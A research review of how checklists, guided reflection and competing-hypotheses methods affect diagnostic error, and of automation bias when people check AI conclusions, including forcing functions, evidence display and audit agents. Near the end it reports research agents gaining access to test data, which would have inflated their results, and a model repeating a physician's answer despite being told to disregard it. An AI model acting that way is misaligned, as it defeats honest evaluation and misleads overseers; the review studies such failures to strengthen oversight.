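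Elaborate designs can also do worse than plain ones. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared root cause analysis agents on 90 cases. Simple agents that could query the data freely beat the best published hand-designed agent by 14 to 24 percentage points with every model used in both. Raising a simple agent's effort setting didn't help it find the cause sooner. At maximum effort, the model Luna took 52 actions per case instead of 30, and it first queried the component at fault at step 22 instead of step 17.

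## Do checklists and structured methods reduce diagnostic error in people?

Checklists and structured methods make doctors and medical students slightly more accurate on average. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. The average gain was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), excluding three studies that let people train with the tool first. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person using one of these tools would do better than about 58% of people without one.

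That average covers very different tools. Some checklists name possible diagnoses, such as 17 causes of breathlessness. Others prompt a person to examine their reasoning, with questions like "what else can it be?" Guided reflection makes a person write down the evidence for and against each hypothesis. The pooled analysis found no significant differences between subgroups, so it gives no reason to prefer one tool over another. The individual trials suggest some reasons, but most of the trials are small and several contradict each other.

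### A list with the answer, and a list without it

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest test of a checklist. In the study, 90 medical students in Berlin diagnosed six patients with breathlessness, all played by the same actor in short videos. For each patient, the students could order any of 30 tests and stop whenever they liked.

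The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The control group gave only a final diagnosis. The second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The third group got the same instruction as the second, plus a printed list of 17 diagnoses that included the right one for three of their six patients. The researchers warned this group that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

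| | Final diagnosis only | Told to write down alternatives | List with the right diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Time per case | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 28 s | 3 min 52 s | 4 min 20 s |
| Tests ordered, out of 30 | 24 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Checklists that included the correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 6 points when the checklist omitted it and rose by 4 points when people wrote down alternatives without a checklist, but either of these smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

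Every group ordered about the same number of tests, so the list didn't make students investigate more. It seems to have worked by reminding them of diseases. Students who had only the instruction wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases, compared with 89% when the printed list included it. But students often wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another. With the instruction alone, they chose it 16 percentage points less often than they listed it.

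Students who used the incomplete list were 9 points more confident than the control group and took 81 seconds longer, but were no more accurate. Kämmer and colleagues point to earlier research showing that advice generally makes people more confident. Checking a case against 17 possibilities may also feel thorough, even when the correct diagnosis isn't among them.

The researchers say this calls the overall benefit of such lists into question, because no list can include every disease. That seems too pessimistic. If a list contains the right diagnosis with probability *q*, the results imply an average accuracy of

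0.75 × *q* + 0.43 × (1 − *q*).

This is higher than the control group's 0.49 whenever *q* is above about 0.19. Even if the true accuracy with an incomplete list were 0.32, the bottom of its confidence interval, *q* would only have to exceed about 0.40. With a real list, *q* should easily be higher than that. To create the incomplete lists, the researchers had to leave out common causes of breathlessness, and one version omitted pneumonia.

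The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. The diseases missing from a real list would mostly be rare ones, which a doctor is also least likely to think of unaided. A list could therefore raise average accuracy and still make patients with those diseases worse off, because their doctors would be more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

### Why other trials of lists disagree

In *Diagnostic Errors* (Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad, 2022), lists of possible diagnoses did not significantly reduce errors. The participants were 36 fourth-year trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery in Peshawar, who had 20 minutes to diagnose ten written cases. Half of them had a list for each case, and they made slightly fewer errors than the others (*p* = 0.56).

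This is weak evidence that lists don't work. With 18 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is over four times the average effect in the pooled analysis. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample may explain the result.

Some checklists use medical knowledge to tell the reader what to look at, such as the heart rate on an electrocardiogram, without naming diagnoses. *Content-Specific Checklists*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's (AHRQ) summary of trials, includes a 2013 experiment by Sibbald's team with cardiology fellows (doctors training to be heart specialists). The fellows averaged 0.39 errors with such a checklist and 1.04 without it.

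A later trial by an overlapping team did not repeat that success. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, gave electrocardiograms to 40 new residents and 21 cardiology fellows. One checklist prompted them to recall relevant knowledge, and the other to look for biases in their thinking. Neither reduced errors overall, although the researchers think the checklists may help novices. Checklists with medical content have worked in some trials, unlike most general reminders, but they do not work reliably.

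### Reminders to think again

General reminder checklists had no significant effect in most trials. Their appeal is that one card covers every disease. For example, AHRQ describes a checklist called SLOW, which prompts doctors to consider whether they are sure, what is missing from the data, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be. It had no effect on accuracy in a randomised trial with written cases.

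The trial by Sibbald's team was a particularly favourable test of a checklist about biases, because the team deliberately planted biasing information in some cases. If doctors go wrong because they don't notice their own biases, the checklist should have helped there, but it didn't.

Shimizu and colleagues compared both kinds of checklist in medical students. Some students listed the three most likely diagnoses without a checklist. Others used either a list of possible diagnoses for the case or a general checklist by Ely's team, whose items include taking a complete history and pausing for a diagnostic time-out. On difficult cases, the list of diagnoses improved accuracy, but the general checklist did not. On easy cases, using a checklist made the students less accurate.

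One study of a general checklist looks more promising at first. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, tested a checklist called TWED on 88 final-year students in Malaysia. The letters stand for threats to life or limb, "what else?", evidence, and dispositional factors, such as tiredness or a chaotic ward. Two of four existing clinical groups had a two-hour tutorial on diagnostic errors and the checklist. Two weeks later, all the students took a 30-minute test of ten short cases. Each question added a finding, and students judged how it changed the usefulness of, for example, an electrocardiogram. They scored points for agreeing with a panel of ten emergency physicians.

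| Median score | TWED group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First five cases (out of 15) | 9.15 | 8.18 |
| Last five cases (out of 15) | 9.58 | 9.81 |
| Whole test (out of 30) | 18.65 | 18.15 |

Only the difference in the first half was statistically significant. Chew and colleagues believe the checklist helped until students ran short of time and had to abandon it. Some students said they had spent too long on the early cases and rushed the rest.

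That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers expected better scores on the whole test and appear to have split it in half only after finding no overall improvement. They also assigned whole clinical groups, not individual students, so any difference in teaching between the groups could have affected the result. The tutorial may have helped even without the checklist. At most, the study suggests that a general reminder can improve judgement when people have time to use it.

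### Writing down the evidence

Guided reflection requires more work from the person than a reminder does. Mamede and Schmidt describe the most researched version in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*. The doctor reads the case and writes down a diagnosis, then makes three lists: findings that support it, findings that count against it, and findings that should be there if it were right but aren't. The doctor then names an alternative diagnosis and repeats the procedure. After the last alternative, the doctor ranks all the diagnoses and chooses one.

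In one example, a 48-year-old man suddenly coughs, wheezes and struggles for breath while climbing the stairs. A student first considers asthma. The wheezing supports this, as do earlier attacks that followed exertion and passed on their own. The man's lack of any history of allergy counts against it, as does his age, which is rather old for a first attack. The student also notes that two signs of asthma, a prolonged out-breath and the use of extra muscles to breathe, are missing from the case description. The student then repeats these steps for chronic lung disease and a blood clot in the lung.

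The third list matters most for premature closure, because it draws attention to evidence that is missing. An engineer using this method on the failed checkout would have to ask what else a memory leak should have caused, and whether anyone had seen it.

In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) tested a similar procedure on 61 final-year students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to make a diagnosis from each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. One group then reflected on the photograph for three and a half minutes while the other worked on a crossword. Afterwards, everyone gave a final diagnosis.

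The reflection group got 49.7% right and the crossword group 38.4%, but the reflection group was already 5.5 points ahead before reflecting. Its accuracy rose by 3.8 points while the crossword group's fell by 2.1, so the effect of reflection was about 6 points, roughly half the 11.3-point difference in final scores. The researchers also assigned whole groups of students to the two conditions alternately instead of at random.

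Reflection did not make the students better judges of their own accuracy. On the six hardest photographs, those who reflected got 23% right with an average confidence of 59%. If overconfidence causes premature closure, as Al Essa's team suggests, this form of reflection does not remove that cause.

### Right answers abandoned

In a larger experiment, guided reflection did not improve diagnostic accuracy. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, randomly assigned 186 students in Ireland to diagnose four written cases by first impression or by guided reflection. Those who reflected had to give either two or six alternatives to their first diagnosis.

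| | First impression only | Two alternatives | Six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | 47% | 70% | 72% |

Students who reflected were much more likely to think of the right diagnosis, but they didn't choose it more often. Like the AI agent that considered 21 hypotheses per case, they mainly had difficulty choosing among the candidates they had found.

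The students changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, from wrong to right in 30 and from right to wrong in 40. The imbalance could be due to chance, but the result is strong evidence that reconsidering a diagnosis can do harm. Lambe and colleagues call a change from right to wrong "backfiring", and few trials report it. Final accuracy alone doesn't reveal it, because corrections offset the new errors.

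Students asked for six alternatives instead of two came up with only three on average, and their lists were hardly more likely to include the right diagnosis. The researchers had also wondered whether struggling to think of alternatives would make students more confident in their first idea, because they might conclude that there were few good alternatives. It didn't, but the students produced so few extra alternatives that this was a weak test.

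### Who benefits, and on which cases?

Mamede's team has repeatedly found benefits from reflection, but whether it helps may depend on how hard the cases are for the people diagnosing them. In one experiment, residents and medical students diagnosed simple and complex cases by intuition or by deliberate reflection. Reflection raised the residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35% and made no difference on simple ones. It improved the students' accuracy on simple cases but reduced it on complex ones.

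Mamede and Schmidt argue that the effect of reflection depends on what a person knows. It helps with cases of intermediate difficulty, where the person has the relevant knowledge but didn't use it the first time. If they recognise a case immediately, there is nothing to correct, and if the case is far beyond them, reflection gives them more chances to reason their way to a wrong answer.

This would account for the result in Ireland, where students got fewer than half of the cases right at the start. Lambe and colleagues offer another explanation, that students already reason slowly and analytically, so their "first impressions" may have involved a good deal of reflection. *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* fits the first explanation. Primary care paediatricians who used a brief checklist to read children's electrocardiograms were not significantly better at detecting signs of a risk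 of sudden death. This suggests that a checklist may not be enough when the reader lacks specialist knowledge.

However, this explanation can fit almost any result, because if reflection fails, researchers can say afterwards that the cases were too easy or too hard. To test it properly, they would have to measure each participant's knowledge of the diseases beforehand and predict who will benefit. Doctors also can't easily tell in advance when reflection will help, because some cases that seem obvious need a second look. Most of the research on deliberate reflection comes from Mamede and Schmidt's own programme, so independent trials deserve particular weight.

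The largest independent trial that Mamede and Schmidt discuss found no benefit. In it, Ilgen and colleagues had almost 400 clinicians name their three most likely diagnoses for each case and then list the features that did and didn't fit each one. Mamede and Schmidt reply that this changes their method in an important way. In their procedure, the doctor starts with one hypothesis and looks for another only after finding evidence against it. Listing three diagnoses at the start leaves less room for the evidence to suggest a new one.

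Some evidence supports the general point about timing. Instructions to consider every finding before reaching a diagnosis have not helped, and neither have warnings that a case may contain misleading information. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, an earlier review by the same two researchers, found the largest benefits when doctors had to check an existing diagnosis against evidence from the case. But the order of the steps can't fully explain the results, because the Irish students also started from a single diagnosis and did not benefit.

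The benefit may also come simply from looking at the case again. Mamede and Schmidt cite a study in which people who went through a case a second time improved as much as those who followed the full procedure. The trial in Brazil can't separate the effect of the procedure from that of a second look, because the students who did a crossword didn't look at the cases again. Extra time alone is a less likely explanation. Khan and colleagues also gave one group of trainees 30 minutes for ten cases and another group 15, and the groups made about the same number of errors. But the group with 30 minutes used only 16 more seconds per case, so most of the extra time went unused.

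In another experiment by Sibbald's team, residents used a checklist after examining a patient's heart, and their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%. According to AHRQ, the checklist helped only when residents could get more information while they used it. The gain is small and comes from a single study, but it makes sense that new information would matter, because a doctor who realises that a crucial sign is missing from the notes can't do much about it without going back to the patient.

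The evidence for reflection seems strongest when the source of error is known. In one experiment, residents read a Wikipedia page about a disease in the morning, and in the afternoon they misdiagnosed similar-looking diseases more often. Reflecting on those cases brought their accuracy back to the level of residents who had not read the page. In another experiment, residents compared diseases that cause jaundice or diarrhoea. A week later, the researchers tried to mislead them with a case of hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, and the earlier comparison protected them. The second result bears on the dispute over bias and knowledge, because it suggests that the lasting benefit comes from knowing how similar-looking diseases differ rather than from remembering a warning about bias.

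### The matrix that intelligence analysts use

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem, and many learn a method called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it to stop analysts from picking a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and then chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more support.

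For the failed checkout, part of the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Memory leak | Database lock |
|---|---|---|
| Payments time out | Consistent | Consistent |
| Memory use is climbing | Consistent | Consistent |
| Memory use began to climb on every server in the same minute | Inconsistent | Consistent |

Only the third row helps to choose between the hypotheses, because it counts against the leak. The table makes the checkout agent's mistake easy to see, but only if someone has thought of the lock. If the columns were "memory leak" and "disk fault", the table would not include the right answer.

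Experiments with analysts have shown no clear benefit from the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a task where the researchers knew how probable each hypothesis was. The analysts trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It may also have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. *The efficacy of ACH in mitigating serial position effects and confirmation bias in an intelligence analysis scenario* (Whitesmith, 2019) found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

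Comparing hypotheses may still be useful despite these results, because a table of ticks and crosses discards much of the information that a good comparison needs. A piece of evidence can be consistent with two hypotheses and still be ten times more likely under one of them, and a count of inconsistencies gives a decisive finding no more weight than a doubtful one. When analysts skip steps, a study also isn't testing the full method, although a method that trained professionals don't follow has a practical problem even if it is sound in theory.

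### From written cases to real investigations

Most of these trials used written or simulated cases, and the trials of deliberate reflection gave people all the information needed for the diagnosis. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* makes the same point about research on how doctors think in general. A complete written case can't show whether a person would stop gathering evidence too soon, just as a medical exam can't show this about an AI model. The Berlin experiment let students choose their tests, but they faced no penalty for ordering tests and ordered most of them with or without a list.

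Evidence from real clinics is scarce. In a 2015 trial by Ely and Graber, primary care physicians used lists of possible diagnoses with their own patients, and AHRQ reports no significant difference. Chew and colleagues had 11 doctors and 15 students use TWED at work for three months and then discuss it. One doctor was about to treat a patient in a wheelchair for a simple respiratory infection. After considering "what else?", the doctor asked about the wheelchair and learned from the family that the patient had suddenly lost the ability to walk two hours earlier. A student described a patient who everyone believed had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, because a neurologist had said so. The patient's brisk reflexes didn't fit, and further tests led to another diagnosis.

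Both cases show that a reminder can prompt someone to collect new evidence. But people remember the times a checklist helped them better than the times it led to a fruitless search, and the study did not measure accuracy. The doctors mostly used "what else?" and "evidence" when something had not gone as expected. An early mistake might never prompt the question if nothing surprising follows, as when the leak seems to go away after the engineer restarts the service.

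### What this suggests for agents and reviewers

The human trials suggest that giving an agent relevant knowledge would help more than telling it to be careful. The tests of EVD-Harness also supported this. Its review sometimes blocked correct answers, much as reflection led the Irish students to abandon theirs. The trial of the heart-examination checklist suggests that an agent should also be able to collect new evidence when a check finds a gap.

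These findings apply only partly to AI models, because people and models fail at these methods for different reasons. A tired student runs out of time or can't recall a disease. A model's training data may cover nearly every disease, the model can fill in a large table in seconds, and software can force it to complete every step that the intelligence analysts skipped. But it can also fill the table with plausible entries that it never checked. An agent might therefore benefit from a method that failed because people found it tedious, but gain little from one that helped doctors by jogging their memory.

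Students were more confident when they had an incomplete list, and reviewers may react the same way. An engineer who sees five possible causes in an agent's report may feel that the agent has covered everything, even if the real cause isn't among them. The gain from a complete list is equally relevant to reviewers, because it shows that people can make good use of a possibility someone else thought of.

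But reviewers do a different job from the people in these trials. The students in Berlin formed their own diagnoses using a generic list, and the doctors who reflected were checking their own first ideas. A reviewer starts with a machine's conclusion, usually with an argument for it, and any alternatives come from the same machine. Two separate questions are whether lists that a computer generates for a particular case help or mislead, and how much the machine's conclusion sways the reviewer before any alternative appears.

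## How does an AI's single conclusion affect the person who checks it?

A wrong conclusion from an AI makes the person checking it more likely to be wrong, even when that person has relevant training and all the evidence needed to spot the mistake. Making reviewers think about the case before they see the conclusion helps somewhat, and tools that make checking easier may help more. But in most experiments the reviewers could see the whole case, while an agent that settles on a conclusion too early gives its reviewer only part of it.

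### Cockpits and control rooms

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew with computerised cockpits. They described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". By this definition, a reviewer with automation bias makes much the same mistake as an agent that closes early, because both stop looking once they have an answer.

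*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured how an automated aid affects people's attention. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the computer was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

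The computer did not alert students to six of the 100 events. Students who had the computer missed an average of 2.44 of those six (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (errors of commission), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

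The students with the computer still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for those without it. Automation bias therefore means that people miss some problems they would have caught alone, though they can still do better overall with the machine than without it.

The students underestimated the computer's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was right about 94% of the time, so too much faith in its accuracy doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors.

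Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, although the second student also had arithmetic problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction didn't help either, nor did telling students in training that they must verify. Teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them was the only remedy that helped. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

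The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on a system. That awareness may help an engineer question a diagnosis of a memory leak, but nothing in the experiment suggests it would help her notice that nobody had checked the database.

Wrong advice can also do more damage than losing the advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated process control system with an aid that was right for several trials in a row, then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Both changes made people less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis did so much more. People who lost the aid knew they had to find the fault themselves. An agent that reports "undetermined" puts its reviewer in a similar position, so it is probably safer than one that confidently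 names the wrong cause.

Wickens and colleagues recommend that such aids show when their confidence is low. This only works if that confidence is accurate, but the Qwen models in Feng's tests had near-total confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

Experience doesn't seem to be enough to prevent complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't overcome it, and that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. An engineer handling several alerts while customers complain about failed payments is in that situation.

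### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training in AI protects doctors from automation bias. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

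Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

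These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, since the average of 90.5% and 62% is about 76%. This estimate is rough, because noticing one error could have made a physician distrust good advice in other cases. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the published trial, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been even larger.

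The trial shows that physicians often failed to filter out the AI's errors, even though they had the complete case, could choose whether to consult the AI, and had recently been trained in its weaknesses. It doesn't show that AI advice is worse than none, because the comparison group received error-free AI advice and no group worked without AI. The 14-point difference also doesn't estimate the harm in everyday use, because the AI's advice contained errors in half the cases, far more than a good model would normally make.

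Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and underuse good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without access to a language model. Access made no significant difference to their scores, even though the model alone had a median score of 92% and physicians using conventional resources had one of 74%. The physicians with access evidently didn't make full use of the model. Any remedy for automation bias has to avoid making this problem worse.

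### Does it matter who goes first?

An obvious precaution is for the reviewer to form a view before seeing the AI's conclusion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, pasted their answer into the system along with the case, and then decided whether to revise it. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised each one.

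Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to reliably detect one of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored without AI. That baseline came from the first answers of the group that answered before seeing the AI, so some of that group's improvement might have come from looking at the case again. After the group consulted the AI, its scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12, and stayed the same in 83.

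This is not evidence that reviewers should see the AI's conclusion first. The AI scored 87% on its own, so relying on it was usually a good idea, and the order that led to more reliance would be expected to do well. Testing which order better protects reviewers against a wrong conclusion would take a trial with planted errors, like Qazi's.

The trial also revealed a problem with having the physician answer first. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it had access to the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's and the AI's lists in a random sample of 58 cases. When the physician had answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Its next steps also overlapped completely with the physician's more often, in 52% of cases compared with 24%. Telling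 the model to disregard the physician's answer didn't always prevent this overlap.

A physician who sees the AI agree may take this as a second opinion, even though the AI is partly repeating the physician's own view. Nearly all participants in both groups said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. At least for software, a reviewer can easily address this by writing down a first impression where the agent can't read it and later comparing it with the agent's conclusion.

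### Making people think first

Designers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for an interface that interrupts automatic acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs, and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. An AI tool can do something similar by delaying its suggestion or by making people commit to their own answer before they see the suggestion.

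The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made a suggestion and explained it, but in a quarter of the questions it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. The table shows how well they identified the right ingredient.

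| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled people's accuracy, but they were still far less accurate on those questions than people who had no AI. Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors.

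Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which suggests that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that people with forcing were correct on roughly 67% of those questions, compared with roughly 72% for people with only an explanation. If the same gains and losses applied to an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. It could still be worthwhile if the AI's remaining errors were serious enough, as they might be when an agent recommends surgery or a change to working code.

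People's ratings of the interfaces were a poor guide to which ones protected them from the AI's errors. They found the versions with forcing more complex, and the more they trusted the AI or liked an interface, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Forcing helped everyone identify the right ingredient, but only people who enjoy demanding mental work became significantly better at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

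Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder version, in which the AI explained only part of its solution and people had to work out the rest. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting mistakes in a text. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than no explanation did, but full explanations worked better.

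That last result seems to conflict with the meal experiment, where explanations didn't protect people. The difference may be how easy the AI's answer was to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. When the whole path is marked on a network, anyone can check it by adding up the distances. An explanation of how a memory leak slows payments gives the engineer nothing comparable to check, but a database query she can run with one click would.

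Results in the wider literature are too mixed to assume that any particular interface will work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. The interventions made people better at this in seven studies and worse in five, and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results may not predict how an experienced engineer or doctor would behave.

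### Showing the evidence

Another approach is to put the evidence next to the conclusion so the reviewer can judge it directly. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 online participants, who each reviewed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, they saw the verdict, how certain the AI was, and two documents they could open on the same screen. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

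Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or gave an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on its explanations instead of the documents.

This is encouraging, but everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much access to them improved people's decisions. It also measured which information people said was useful, which isn't always the information that changed their minds.

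A small pilot for the study suggests that the wording of the task matters. When the researchers asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they asked instead whether to use its verdict and set a limit of five minutes. Someone designing a review process might prefer the first version, because an engineer asked "what caused the outage?" may look at the evidence more closely than one asked "do you approve this report?"

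The evidence must also be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on an AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time, yet relied less on wrong answers when sources were listed. They suggest that the sources' credibility may have mattered more than their content. The experiment's researchers had checked the sources beforehand, but an agent's report may link to a dozen equally reassuring graphs that nobody opens.

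### Using AI to check AI

Reviewers could also get help from other models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for the advice on each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

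The planted errors may have made the ratings look more useful than they would normally be, because the three rating models had no particular tendency to make those errors themselves. Kim and colleagues found that when a model makes a mistake of its own, other models often make the same one. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the ratings, so it can't show which of them helped.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving reviewers an AI assistant that can investigate the work. The system carries out scientific research in rounds, and a scientist chooses or edits the hypothesis for each round. It saves every query, result and version of the code. A separate "audit agent" can search this record, trace a claim back to the analysis behind it, and repeat that analysis or run a new one.

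The researchers inserted errors into the work and asked people to review it. Reviewers with an audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and the code. Scientists who worked with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. In a separate test without human reviewers, an audit agent scored 96.5% on a measure that combines the share of inserted errors it found with the share of its reports that were correct.

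Multiples like these can be large just because the unaided reviewers found very little, and they don't show how many errors remained. One group also had a fuller record as well as an assistant, so the record may explain some of the gain. The gain is still large enough to suggest that reviewers fail mainly because checking takes too much work. Few reviewers, however conscientious, can read tens of thousands of lines of code before approving a result.

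In one case, audit agents exposed a problem that might have left no sign in the finished paper. While building a predictive model, the research agents had gained access to the test data, which would have made the model look better than it was. The researchers found the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier version, blocked the access, and ran the work again.

Premature closure often leaves no false statement for a reviewer to find, whereas an inserted error is usually something false that a reviewer can trace and contradict. In the checkout case, the memory graphs are accurate, so an audit agent that only traced claims to their sources would approve them. To catch the problem, it would have to identify what else could have produced the same graphs and then run the missing query. DiscoveryAgent's audit agents can run further analyses, but finding inserted errors doesn't test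 whether they would run that query.

### When the agent chose the evidence

An agent that closes early can mislead its reviewer through both its conclusion and the evidence it gathered. The engineer who reads the report on the failed checkout sees two memory graphs because the agent already suspected memory. Even if she ignores the agent's conclusion and studies the graphs herself, she may well conclude that there is a memory leak. Her agreement would feel like independent confirmation, even though the agent's early hypothesis determined which evidence she saw.

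How much she should believe the report depends on what the agent would have written if the cause had been different. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a leak after reading = odds before × P(report if leak) / P(report if lock).

Suppose a reviewer considers a leak and a lock equally likely beforehand, and no other cause is possible. Both causes make memory use climb, so an agent that looks only at memory will write the same report in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should still put the chance of a leak at 50%.

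Now suppose the agent also ran a database query that exposes a lock 90% of the time when there is one. If the cause were a lock, the agent would wrongly report a leak only 10% of the time. The ratio is then 1 / 0.1, or 10, and she should be about 91% confident in the leak. The two reports might contain the same graphs and explanation. The difference in confidence comes from a check that found nothing, which a short report could easily leave out. A reviewer therefore needs to know which checks the agent ran, including those that found nothing, as well as the evidence for its conclusion.

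This weakens the other remedies. Forming a view first gives reviewers little protection if they base it on evidence the agent selected. Showing the source documents helps only if the decisive one is among them. A traffic light based on three other models' judgments could turn green for the memory leak, since those models would be judging the same two graphs.

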